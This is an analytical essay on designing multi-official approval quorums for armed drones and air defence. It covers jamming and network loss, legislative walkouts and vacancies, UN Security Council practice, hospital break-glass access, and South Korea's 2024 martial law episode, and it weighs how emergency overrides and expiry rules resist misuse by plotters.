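More launch centres would not have prevented the outage, because one faulty centre disrupted the network that all of them used. Approvers who share a channel have the same weakness, so they need a quick way to disconnect a member whose equipment floods the channel.

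Officials said that the backup, an airborne command post that takes over when crews stop answering, could still have fired the missiles. Nobody had activated it because the country was not on high alert. The silos' intrusion alarms were also offline, according to a report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010). Security teams had to check all 50 sites in person, which took several hours.

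Blair, the former Minuteman crew member, thought the public debate had missed the greater danger. In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* he explained that the missiles wait about 30 minutes after an illicit launch command so that crews can cancel it. During the outage, no crew could have detected or cancelled such a command. Officials replied that an accidental launch was impossible, and Blair accepted that an attacker would also have needed the unlock codes. The outage still weakened both safety and liveness, because the same cables carried orders to launch and orders to cancel.

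President Obama ordered a review of whether hackers could do the same or worse. Blair said it found that a cyberattack could have disabled the missiles, but one of its co-authors told VICE News that "everything came back clean". The review was still classified when they spoke in 2017, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

In the 1990s the Pentagon found that outsiders might have been able to take over a radio transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines, according to Blair's newspaper article *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat. The Navy then told crews never to accept an unexpected order unless they could verify it through a second source. This protects against forgery, but an enemy who jams the second source can now block a genuine order.

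*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a US military instruction that uses peacetime tests to rate the radio link from the airborne post to the silos. The link is satisfactory at 99% connectivity and unacceptable below 96%. The test results are secret. The instruction also defines the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out, but omits it when calculating whether a weapon will reach its target. Hayes thinks this omission may give commanders false confidence.

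### Jamming in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam each other's drones (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026, *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*). Reliable figures on how often jamming cuts a control link are scarce, since both armies have reason to keep them secret. The growing use of fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable and so have no radio signal to jam, is indirect evidence that it happens often. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*).

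A cable protects only the link between the operator and the drone, and approvals from distant officials still have to reach the operator. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that trouble with Starlink, a satellite internet service, threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones. If all five approvers relied on one such service, its failure would cut them all off at once. Russia has linked some long-range drones in mesh networks, in which each drone relays messages for the others (Moroziuk, 2026, *'Very difficult to defeat'*), so a message can travel around a broken link.

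Another response is to let the drone finish its mission without its operator. Some Ukrainian drones can do this after jamming cuts the link, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). Valle (2026) explains in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still fly most of the route by hand, and neural networks recognize objects and steer the last stretch.

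Drones that receive their target before departure need no operator link. Ukraine therefore has to jam the satellite navigation of such Russian drones instead, and Russia has been fitting antennas that resist this (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*). According to Murdoch (2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation*), Russian drones can also navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that two zones of jamming over Kyiv block drones guided by GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city.

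Jamming pushes armies to make the human decision earlier. A quorum can approve a drone's target before take-off, but if the drone then flies without a link, nobody can withdraw that approval when a school bus stops beside the target.

### Agreement among robots when messages go missing

Engineers have tested whether groups of robots can agree over bad networks. In *Buzz* (2015), simulated robots had to find the highest identity number among them. The drones in *ROS and Buzz* (2017) had to confirm that they had all finished one step, such as taking off, before starting the next. In Horaira's *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), drones divided up the positions in a formation without a central planner. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), by Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, real robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark while up to four of them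 tried to prevent it.

| Experiment | Units | Messages lost | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buzz* | 1,000 simulated robots | 75% | At most 1.5 seconds | Agreed; much slower at 95% loss |
| *ROS and Buzz* | 6 simulated drones | Up to 90% | Longer as losses rose | Always agreed |
| Horaira | 34 simulated drones | 50% | About 19 seconds at ten steps a second | Succeeded in 98% of runs |
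| Pacheco and colleagues | 12 real robots | No set rate; range about 15 cm | About 7 minutes per trial | No wrong agreement in 200 trials |

Robots can agree despite such heavy losses because they keep resending messages, and the same method works for approvals. Suppose half of all messages are lost at random, and an approval counts only if both the request and the answer get through. One attempt then has a 10% chance of collecting three of five approvals. If the officials have already decided and their devices try ten times, the chance rises to 99.8%. Ten attempts take three seconds at one every 0.3 seconds, the interval used in a test in *Distributed Consensus Network* (2025).

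Random loss is much easier to overcome than jamming, because a jammer can block every message for as long as it transmits. *SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by assuming that every drone can always reach every other. Drones can also agree on the wrong result. In *MacroSwarm* (2024), simulated drones sometimes settled on a value other than their leader's when 40% of messages were lost.

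Protocols that are fast on a good network may also slow down when messages are lost. *A Hierarchical Model for Fast Distributed Consensus in Dynamic Networks* (2020) compared Fast Raft with standard Raft on five computers. Fast Raft took about half as long when few messages were lost, but it slowed as losses rose towards 10%, while Raft's speed barely changed. In *Implementation and Evaluation of Fast Raft for Hierarchical Consensus* (2025), the slowdown began at about 4% loss.

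The robots in *Swarm Oracle* are the closest match to a command quorum because some of them were hostile. Robots holding two-thirds of the voting weight had to take part in each decision. When four of the 12 robots were attackers, the most the design can withstand, they still took control in five of 400 longer simulated runs. Pacheco and colleagues reduce this risk over time by taking voting weight from robots that vote against the majority or stay silent. A government should not copy the penalty for silence, because an enemy could jam honest officials' communications until their votes hardly counted.

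These robots only had to agree on colours, numbers or positions, not judge whether an order was lawful. The experiments suggest that a partly working network would add seconds to an approval, while the officials' deliberation takes minutes.

### What a cut-off system should do

The CAP theorem implies that a drone that has lost contact must either wait or risk following a cancelled order, so the designer has to decide in advance which it will do.

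| Rule when contact is lost | What an enemy gains by jamming | What a plotter in the government gains by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the force at will | Disables drones that might defend the government |
| Return to base | Clears the drones from an area | Clears the area he wants to seize |
| Continue the last approved task | Keeps an outdated order in force | Prevents anyone from cancelling an order he got by deceit |
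| Accept a smaller local quorum | Needs fewer corrupt approvers | Needs fewer accomplices |

When a drone that might use force against people loses contact, stopping is the safest response. Stopping is a poor rule for air defence, because an enemy is likely to start jamming just as the missiles arrive. A base's defences should instead keep working within limits the quorum approved beforehand. Returning to base suits patrol drones, as long as they can find their way when the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation.

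Allowing a smaller local quorum when the network breaks is the most dangerous choice. Like a threshold that falls when an official goes missing, it gives a plotter a reason to cause the disruption. It also lets separated groups issue contradictory orders.

An expiry time makes it safer to continue the last task because it limits how long a cancelled order can stay in effect. Horaira's simulation offers some evidence that expiry also keeps a group working. Each drone's claim to a position loses half its strength every h steps unless the drone renews it, and the others ignore it after about 7h steps, so a destroyed drone can't hold a position forever, whichever messages are lost. When half of all messages were lost, a simpler method whose claims never expired succeeded in 5% of runs. An untuned version with expiring claims, which also let drones bid again for better positions, succeeded in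 89%. The figures don't carry over to approvals, because these were claims to positions in a formation.

Horaira also points out that if the expiry time is short, a working drone may lose its position because its renewals went missing. Approvals involve the same trade-off. Suppose three officials approve a 12-hour patrol, and the drones are sent a signed notice every minute that the order still stands, but each notice has a 50% chance of being lost. A drone that stops after ten missed notices in a row has about a 29% chance of abandoning a lawful patrol. Waiting for 20 missed notices cuts this to about 0.03%, but the drone may then follow a cancelled order for up to 20 minutes.

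An enemy who can jam for 20 minutes can still end the patrol. But a plotter who cuts the link to prevent a cancellation gains only 20 minutes rather than the rest of the night. The approvers' own devices should sign the notices that keep the order in force, since a plotter who controlled a central server could otherwise keep sending them after the officials had cancelled the order.

Expiry also depends on the drone's clock. If the drone gets the time from satellite navigation signals, an attacker who fakes those signals could turn the clock back and keep an expired order in force. An onboard clock that ignores outside signals during the mission prevents this, and it only needs to stay accurate for a few hours.

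## Boycotts and vacancies that deny a quorum

A command can fail to get a quorum even when the network works perfectly, because members may not send their approvals. Legislators have blocked bills by walking out, and governments have stopped agencies from acting by not filling vacant seats. How well these tactics work depends on how the rules count absent members and vacant seats.

### Absence and "no" votes

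An m-of-n threshold counts approvals against the whole membership, so an official's absence has the same effect as a refusal. Many legislatures instead count votes only among the members present. That rule alone would let one member pass a law in an otherwise empty chamber, so they also set an attendance quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present before a vote can take place.

| Rule for five officials | Fewest approvals that can authorize | "No" votes that block if all attend | Absences that block |
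|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of those present | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Majority of those present, at least three attending | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority of those present, at least four attending | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 approvals | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last two rules both need three approvals, but under the four-person attendance rule two absentees can block any vote. Opponents can therefore achieve more by staying away than by voting "no". Suppose three officials favour a deployment and two oppose it. If both opponents stay away, only three people attend and no vote can take place. If one of them attends and votes "no", she completes the quorum and the deployment passes by three to one.

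When a seat is vacant, someone also has to decide whether to include it when calculating the quorum. In January 2025 all 67 Republicans in Minnesota's House of Representatives came to open the session, and every Democrat stayed away. The House has 134 seats, but one was vacant because a court had found that the winner did not meet the residency requirement. The Republicans held half of the seats but were a majority of the 133 remaining members, and they elected a speaker. In *Simon v. Demuth* (2025), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state constitution bases the quorum on the total number of seats, so 68 members were needed. The court also noted that passing a law takes more than a majority of a quorum, so 35 votes are not enough when 68 members attend.

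During a walkout in 2021, a Democrat's resignation lowered the Texas House's attendance requirement from 100 to 99, and exactly 99 members then registered as present, according to The Texas Tribune's *After a nearly six-week exodus over GOP voting bill, enough Democrats return* (2021). If vacancies lower the requirement, an opponent who resigns in protest helps the majority, and a plotter gains by forcing opponents out. If they don't, each empty seat has the same effect as a member who permanently refuses to attend.

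### Walkouts in Texas and Oregon

The Texas House normally needs 100 of its 150 members present for a quorum. In August 2025 Republicans held 88 seats, according to CBS News' *Texas House Democrats return to Austin as Republicans resume redistricting effort*, which gave them a majority but not a quorum on their own. Under pressure from President Trump, they wanted a new congressional map that would give their party up to five more seats in the U.S. House. With everyone present, the 62 Democrats could not have supplied the 75 "no" votes needed to defeat the map, but they could deny a quorum if 51 of them stayed away.

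More than 50 Texas House Democrats left the state on 3 August. Attendance stayed around 95, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas House Democrats return to Capitol, ending walkout over redistricting plan* (2025). The radio station HPPR (2025) reported that Republican leaders issued civil arrest warrants, tried to extradite the absentees from Illinois and opened investigations. The special session failed because of the walkout, but Governor Greg Abbott promptly called another with nearly the same agenda. The Democrats returned on 18 August, after 15 days, and Abbott signed the redistricting map into law on 29 August.

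The absentees had to stay away every day because the majority needed only one day with 100 members present. A boycott like this can delay a decision that has no firm deadline but is unlikely to stop it for good.

Abbott also asked the Texas Supreme Court to remove the Democrats' leader, Gene Wu, from office. The court declined, and Chief Justice Blacklock (2026) explained in *In Re State of Texas* that the state constitution gives the members who are present the power to compel attendance, and that political pressure had restored the quorum without the courts. In April 2026, a month before that ruling, a House committee billed 53 Democrats a total of $421,890, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Most owed $8,354, more than their annual salary of $7,200.

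Oregon had already tried a harsher penalty. Its Senate needs 20 of its 30 members present, so 11 absent members can deny it a quorum. In 2022, 68.3% of voters approved Measure 113, which bars legislators from the next term if they have ten or more unexcused absences in one session. The following year Republicans walked out for 43 days, from 3 May to 15 June. The previous record was nine days, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Supreme Court upholds secretary of state’s interpretation of Measure 113*.

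AP (2024) reported that the walkout by Republicans in the Oregon Senate stalled hundreds of bills. The Republicans returned after winning what Jefferson Public Radio (2026) called "significant concessions". In *Knopp v. Griffin-Valade* (2024), the Oregon Supreme Court then confirmed that the ten senators who had exceeded the limit on absences could not serve the next term. That penalty may have discouraged other walkouts, but it didn't prevent this one, the longest in the state's history.

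It may also have weakened the senators' reasons to attend afterwards. Democrats needed at least three Republicans in the chamber each day. Before the ruling, the Salem Reporter quoted Tim Knopp, one of the senators facing disqualification, as saying that if they lost, his members would "literally have no reason to show up" unless they could make a difference.

A penalty that applies only from the tenth absence also leaves the first nine unpunished. On 18 February 2026, all 12 Republican senators missed a session (Parks, 2026). Their absence delayed a vote on moving a referendum until at least 23 February, and the governor had to sign the bill by 25 February, according to the school boards' association OSBA (2026). In air defence the deadline may be minutes away, so an official could block a command by being absent once.

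### The Soviet boycott of the Security Council

In 1950 the UN Security Council had 11 members. Under the UN Charter, an important decision needed seven votes, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. The Soviet Union, one of the five, boycotted the Council's meetings from January to August because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat. Read literally, the Charter let the Soviet Union block important decisions just by being absent.

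The Council had been moving towards a different reading. At an earlier meeting on Indonesia, when Ukraine's representative was absent, the Council's president said that an absent member must count as having abstained, and nobody objected. Ukraine had no veto, so this didn't settle how to treat a permanent member's absence. But the Council already allowed permanent members to abstain without blocking a decision.

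North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Two days later the UN Security Council recommended that UN members help the South repel the attack. *Security Council resolution 83 (1950)* records seven votes in favour, one against, two members not voting and the Soviet Union absent. The Soviet Union replied that the decision was unlawful without all five permanent members present. It also counted only six valid votes, because it did not recognize the Chinese Nationalists' vote, according to the encyclopedia article *Soviet boycott of the United Nations*.

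The members who attended decided how to treat the Soviet Union's absence, and the Soviet Union wasn't there to vote "no". But the resolution needed seven votes and got exactly seven. If one of its supporters had also been absent, it would have failed regardless of whether the Council counted an absence as a veto.

### Seats that nobody filled

Vacancies can deny a body its quorum even if every serving member attends. South Korea's Constitutional Court has nine seats. According to a symposium on the blog I-CONnect, the law required seven justices to hear a case, and six must agree to remove an official. Three justices were due to leave in October 2024, and the parties could not agree on who should choose their successors.

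The opposition had some reason to wait, because it had impeached Lee Jin-sook, the head of the broadcasting regulator, and she remained suspended until the court ruled on her case. More than 1,200 cases were pending, according to The Korea Times' *3 Constitutional Court justices to retire, sparking fears of operational paralysis* (2024). Lee asked the court to suspend the seven-justice rule. The court unanimously agreed on 14 October, a few days before the vacancies would have left it without a quorum, The Asia Business Daily reported.

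In December parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol over his declaration of martial law, and the suspension of the quorum rule allowed his trial to begin with six justices. The opposition, which had stood to gain from a paralysed court in October, now needed a working one. Removal takes six votes, so any one of the six justices could have saved Yoon, whereas on a full bench of nine it would have taken four. The justices disagreed about whether six of them should rule at all, according to The Korea Times (2024). Two more joined on 1 January 2025, and in April all eight voted to remove him.

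The US National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, has five seats and needs three members to act. At the end of 2007 it had four members and was about to lose two. It delegated its powers to a group of three, and after one of them left, the other two carried on. They had decided almost 600 cases by March 2010, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Later that year, the US Supreme Court held in *New Process Steel, L. P. v. National Labor Relations Board* that two members could not exercise the board's powers, so the pair had decided those cases without lawful authority.

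In January 2025, two of the National Labor Relations Board's five seats were again empty when President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, one of the three remaining members. The three vacancies formed a blocking set, which denied the board a quorum and kept it from issuing decisions for almost 11 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Regains Quorum as Senate Confirms Trump Labor Slate* (2025). New appointments restored the quorum in December. But the board normally overturns precedent only with three votes, and its three members split two to one on most major issues. It therefore avoided controversial cases until a fourth member joined in August 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

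A president who can dismiss approvers and delay replacing them could prevent a quorum without persuading anyone to stay away. If his own supporters attacked parliament, he could use vacancies to keep the other officials from sending drones to defend it. To send the drones against protesters, he would also need to choose the replacements, because an empty seat adds no approvals.

In April 2025, South Korea's Constitutional Court suspended two nominations to its own bench eight days after the acting president, Han Duck-soo, made them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Suspends Effectiveness of 'Korean Judge Nomination' After 8 Days*. A body can suspend appointments like this only if it has enough members left to act.

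### Should a minority be able to block?

Only Oregon, Texas, Indiana and Tennessee require two-thirds attendance in their legislatures, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState. In nearly all other states, the majority party can hold a vote whenever all its members turn up. Supporters of the two-thirds requirement say it gives the majority a reason to bargain, as Oregon's majority did in 2023. Blacklock's 2021 opinion on compelled attendance, *In re Greg Abbott*, described the Texas quorum clause as a balance between the minority's right to resist legislation and the majority's prerogative to conduct business.

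A minority veto matters most when the majority is trying to make itself harder to remove. Voters can usually punish a bad law at the next election, but they have less chance to do so if the law redraws the districts in the majority's favour, as Democrats said the Texas map did. A president who used armed drones against the opposition could interfere with the next election much more directly, so officials may have to stop him before he acts.

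The case against such a veto is that a small group can block all other business to get its way. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes Abbott's argument that lawmakers who stay away until one session ends could do the same to "any, and every" session. The senators who walked out in Oregon mainly opposed bills on abortion, transgender care and guns, but their absence stopped unrelated bills too. Under an m-of-n threshold, an official can refuse one command and approve the next. If she boycotts the whole system until she gets her way, she also puts air defence at risk.

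Repeated boycotts also give the majority a reason to weaken or abolish the quorum rule. A 2024 resolution in the Oregon Legislature proposed reducing the attendance requirement from two-thirds to a majority. After the 2025 walkout, Texas legislators restricted absentees' fundraising and took away two years of seniority for each day absent after the third, as The Texas Tribune's *Texas Legislature approves stiff penalties, fundraising limits for lawmakers who leave state* (2025) reported.

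If a legislature can't meet, the existing laws usually stay in force. Blocking a drone deployment against protesters is similar, because the drones stay at their base. But blocking the defence of a city helps the attacker. A government therefore has good reason to let a small minority block domestic deployments, but not air defence.

### Remedies for deliberate absence

Treating silence as a refusal is safest, and a plain m-of-n threshold already does this. A usurper can still block lawful commands by keeping approvers away, but he can't turn their silence into approvals. If silence counted as consent, a president with one loyal official in a 3-of-5 quorum could get his order through by jamming two other officials' phones, or three if he had no loyal officials. Deciding by a majority of those who answer is also dangerous, because fewer approvals are needed as officials go missing.

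The Security Council's practice suggests a compromise. A command could need three approvals out of five, with a judge among the five who can veto it only by sending a signed "no", so she could not block it by staying away. But a plotter who had three approvals from the other four members could prevent her veto by detaining her before she answered.

Compelled attendance works better in a legislature than in a command quorum. The Texas House's rules let a majority of those present order the arrest of absentees, and a member brought in by officers counts toward the quorum even if she votes "no". In a 3-of-5 command quorum, an approver's presence achieves nothing unless she consents, and consent from an official under arrest is worthless as a safeguard. A usurper who controlled the police could also abuse the power to arrest approvers. The law could instead require every approver to answer yes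 or no, from wherever she is, and let a court penalize unexplained silence afterwards.

Alternates are useful when an approver is ill or dead, but their value against a boycott depends on who names them. An alternate chosen by the opposition leader's party will probably stay away too, while one chosen by the president would deprive the opposition of its vote. The party or institution behind each approver should therefore name the alternate in advance. The alternate should take over only if the approver is silent, not if she has signed a refusal. A determined party can still boycott the quorum under this rule, but the president can't use the boycott to take its seat.

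If the approval threshold fell over time, a boycott could only delay an order, but a usurper would also know how long to wait. If a 3-of-5 rule became 2-of-5 after a week, a president with two loyal officials could send his order again the following week. It would pass even if the other three had refused, unless a signed refusal kept the threshold at three.

The UN has a precedent for letting one body act in place of another. In November 1950, after the Soviet Union had returned to the Security Council and could use its veto again, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets the Assembly recommend collective action, including force, when the Council is deadlocked. Countries can refuse a recommendation, but a body that took over a command quorum's powers could order the drones to move.

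A usurper would target either the quorum or its substitute, whichever was easier to control. With the illustrative 5% chance that each official is corrupt, a 3-of-5 quorum passes an illegitimate command 0.12% of the time. If a single judge with the same 5% chance could decide whenever the quorum failed to approve, the figure would rise to about 5.1%. The usurper wouldn't have to organize a boycott, since honest officials would send the case to the judge by refusing the command. A substitute body should therefore take over only when approvers have not answered, and should be at least as hard to corrupt as the quorum it replaces.

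## Emergency overrides that lower the number of approvals

A substitute body takes over from approvers who have not answered. An emergency override instead lets fewer of the usual approvers act, or even just one of them. Engineers call it a break-glass override, after the pane that people smash to reach a fire alarm. Suppose seven officials control the army's drones under a 5-of-7 rule. The designers of an override then have to settle six things:

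- Who may invoke it: one official, several, or someone outside the quorum.
- What counts as an emergency: a measurable event, such as a missile on radar, or somebody's judgement that the country is in danger.
- How far the threshold falls: from five approvals to three, for example, or to one.
- What it permits: any command, or only a short list.
- When it expires: after a fixed time, or only when somebody ends it.
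- Who reviews it afterwards, and what they can do about misuse.

Hospitals use emergency overrides to open patient records. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual form, in which a clinician treating an unconscious patient can bypass the normal access controls but must give a reason. The system logs what she does, and someone reviews it later.

As with a substitute body, a plotter will choose whichever is easier, the emergency override or the normal quorum. With the same 5% chance that each official is corrupt, a plain 5-of-7 rule passes an illegitimate command 0.0006% of the time. That rises to 5% if one named official can override the rule alone, and to 30% if any of the seven can. The other approvals give no protection against commands the override covers. Safety then depends on the override's limits, such as how it defines an emergency and how long it lasts.

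### Emergency access in hospitals

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital where staff could open records outside their normal permissions. They found that staff used this access too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review, reports that staff in Norway opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and that about 45% of the system's users did so.

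Most of these overrides may have had a good reason, because nobody can predict exactly which doctors and nurses a patient will need. The figures therefore don't show that staff were snooping. But when half of all records are opened this way, a reviewer can no longer take an override as a sign that something unusual has happened.

Routine use also produces more log entries than anyone can check. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, concluded from a simulation that a large hospital could not audit them all, and that auditing even a few percent would be a very large job. Suppose staff use the override 50,000 times in a month, 50 of them improperly. An auditor who checks a random 2% of all uses will find, on average, one of the 50 improper ones.

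If officials invoked the drone override whenever a colleague was slow to answer, the 5-of-7 rule would soon have no practical effect. Frequent use of the override is a sign that the ordinary threshold is too high for some routine commands. Openly lowering the threshold for those commands would keep overrides rare enough for someone to investigate each one.

Hospitals have good reason to make their override easy to use, because a patient can die if staff can't open a record, while an improper look at one usually harms only privacy. Armed drones are different because misusing an override can be as deadly as delay.

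### Do states of emergency damage democracies?

Many constitutions also contain an override, the state of emergency, which lets a leader bypass normal constraints during a grave threat. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, argue that this makes it ideal for leaders who want to weaken democratic institutions while appearing to follow the constitution. Their 2019 working paper, *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A 5% chance of erosion in a normal year, for example, would rise to about 8% during an emergency.

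The emergency may not cause all of the difference. A war or an economic collapse could lead to both an emergency and a decline in democracy. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may also declare an emergency to help him do it. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this when they compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey also reports a clear link between emergencies and faster erosion. Five selected countries can show how leaders misuse emergency powers, but not how often emergencies end harmlessly. Comparing countries with strict and loose emergency rules would help more. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney, 2019) compiles the formal rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. But countries with strict rules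 may also differ in other ways, such as having stronger courts.

The cause matters less to someone designing an override than to a historian, because if would-be autocrats seek out emergency powers, an override will attract the people most likely to abuse it, whether or not it also corrupts anyone.

### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korea's president can declare martial law only after the Cabinet deliberates. He must then notify the National Assembly without delay, and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members, 151 of 300, demand it (Library of Congress, 2024). The law reserves the strongest form of martial law for war or serious disorder that considerably impedes the work of the government and the courts, according to ICONnect.

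President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. He said he was defending the country from "North Korean communist forces" and accused the opposition of sympathizing with the North, but gave no direct evidence (Rising and Kim, 2024, *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*). He also complained that the opposition-controlled Assembly had started 22 impeachment motions against officials.

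The Assembly's speaker, Woo Won-shik, arrived at 10:56 p.m., found police vehicles blocking the gate and climbed over the wall (The Korea Daily's *Fence-hopping Assembly speaker springs into action after declaration of martial law*). The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, broadcast his journey live and asked citizens to come and help lawmakers get inside. At 11:28 p.m. the military announced a suspension of political activities. By about midnight more than 150 lawmakers had reached parliament, though many struggled to get into the chamber.

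Special forces arrived by helicopter and smashed windows to get in, while staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers, according to To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law*. Around 1 a.m., about two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, The Korea Times reported. Security forces began leaving within minutes, but martial law officially ended only at about 4:30 a.m., after an emergency Cabinet meeting.

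The Assembly voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law, but 110 members were absent, and 150 absences would have denied it the majority it needed. If the troops had kept out 40 more members, martial law would have stayed in force until Yoon chose to lift it.

Yoon's soldiers had to fly in, and protesters could stand in front of their vehicles. Armed drones already stationed in the city might have sealed the building before the speaker reached the wall. A legislature that must meet and vote to stop an override therefore offers less protection against a machine force than it did against those soldiers.

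### What the courts found

When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon in April 2025, it ruled that no national emergency had existed. It also found that he had declared martial law without the required Cabinet deliberation, Cabinet members' signatures or notice to the Assembly (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Yoon had argued that he only meant to warn the public about the opposition. The court replied that martial law requires an actual crisis that the police cannot handle, and that a president's own sense of crisis is not enough (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*).

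In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced former South Korean President Yoon to life in prison for rebellion. The judge found that he had illegally used soldiers and police to try to seize the National Assembly, arrest politicians and gain unchecked power for a "considerable" time (Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026)). Yoon has appealed.

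In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for violating Cabinet members' right to deliberate and falsifying the proclamation to hide the violation. Yoon had called 11 members to his office, where several of them say he simply announced his decision. He told nine others too late or not at all, according to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026).

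Prosecutors said that Yoon first called six ministers and added more only to reach the quorum for a Cabinet meeting. But the courts acquitted him of lying about his plans for the meeting (The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026)). The Supreme Court also overturned the conviction of his prime minister, Han Duck-soo, for trying to legitimize the decree through that meeting. It ruled nine to three that prosecutors had not proved he meant to help Yoon, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*.

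The ministers' intentions are disputed, but their presence in the room did not stop the troops. A command quorum would have required signed approvals before the troops could move, so informing the approvers would not have been enough.

An appeals court ruled on 4 December 2026 that Yoon had also tried to create an emergency by approving drone flights into North Korea to provoke an attack that could justify martial law. It sentenced him to 23 years (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026)). In the rebellion case, prosecutors dispute the trial court's finding on when he decided to declare martial law (The Financial News' *Special Prosecutor Team to Appeal Yoon's Life Sentence* (2026)).

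A system that checks radar before lowering its approval threshold could detect that a leader had invented an attack, but not that a leader had provoked one, because the missiles on the radar would be real.

### The case for having an override anyway

A government that refuses to have any override takes a risk, because people blocked by a strict rule often find a way around it. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* notes that people frequently share passwords with coworkers and relatives, and discusses break-glass access as one way to protect privacy better. Minuteman crews slept on duty in breach of the two-person rule, and the Axie DAO let a partner sign on its behalf to keep withdrawals moving.

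If an official lends her card to an aide, the log records the aide's approval as hers, and the aide can keep using the card afterwards. A formal override can record who acted and then expire.

The argument is stronger still in a real attack. If three of the seven officials die, the other four can't approve anything under a 5-of-7 rule. Officers watching missiles approach would have to either do nothing or break into the machine's controls. Preparing for such a break-in would mean teaching the army to bypass the quorum, and a general planning a coup could use the same method.

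This reasoning justifies an override for commands that cannot wait, but not for a domestic deployment that can wait for the full quorum.

### Limits on an override

| Limit | Main benefit | How a plotter might get around it | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by a second body | One leader can't prolong the emergency alone | Keep the body from meeting, if the override continues without its vote | Little, if the vote comes after action begins |
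| Delay before the override starts | Other officials have time to object | Detain them during the delay | Too slow for air defence |
| Automatic expiry | The emergency can't continue by default | Finish before the deadline, or invoke the override again | Protection may lapse during a long attack |
| Narrower powers | A false alarm gives a plotter less to gain | Misclassify the target or change the settings | Other urgent commands still need the full quorum |
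| Penalties | People who expect to face a court may hold back | Seize power and control the courts | Honest officials may hesitate |

Confirmation works much better when the override ends unless the second body approves it. Six South Korean parties proposed such a rule in 2026. Martial law would have lapsed if parliament rejected it or failed to approve it within 48 hours, but the bill did not reach a vote after an opposition filibuster (Reuters' *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* (2026)). A president gains by keeping lawmakers out of the building under the existing rule, but would need a majority of them to get in and vote for him under the proposed one.

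South Korea has passed smaller changes. Since July 2025, soldiers and police may not enter the Assembly without the speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2025). The government must also send the Assembly the Cabinet's minutes, and lawmakers in detention may attend the vote to lift martial law (The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop*). These rules still depend on soldiers and police obeying them. On the second anniversary of the declaration, Lee, now president, was still promising constitutional safeguards (The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026)).

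Expiry matters because leaders often keep emergency powers after a crisis eases. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* gives the example of Hungary, whose parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely in March 2020. But 48 hours is too long for armed drones, which could arrest or kill the opposition in an afternoon. An override for them would need to expire within minutes or hours, and plotters should not be able to renew it with the same few approvals.

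Penalties are the weakest protection against a coup, because its leaders expect to escape them by winning. Yoon declared martial law despite the risk of a life sentence. Penalties may deter subordinates more, since they share the risk and have less to gain.

### A fall from five approvals to three for air defence

An air-defence override can combine several of these limits. Suppose the seven officials normally need five approvals but can defend a city with three. The override could work like this:

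1. Two radar systems, run by different units, both detect a missile or an uncrewed aircraft heading for the city.
2. The system alerts all seven officials, and any three can approve a response.
3. The defences may shoot only at objects in the air, inside a zone already closed to friendly and civilian aircraft. They may not attack people on the ground or launch sites across the border.
4. The authority ends after 30 minutes. Three officials can renew it once, and after that it takes five.
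5. A court receives the log within a day and reviews every use.

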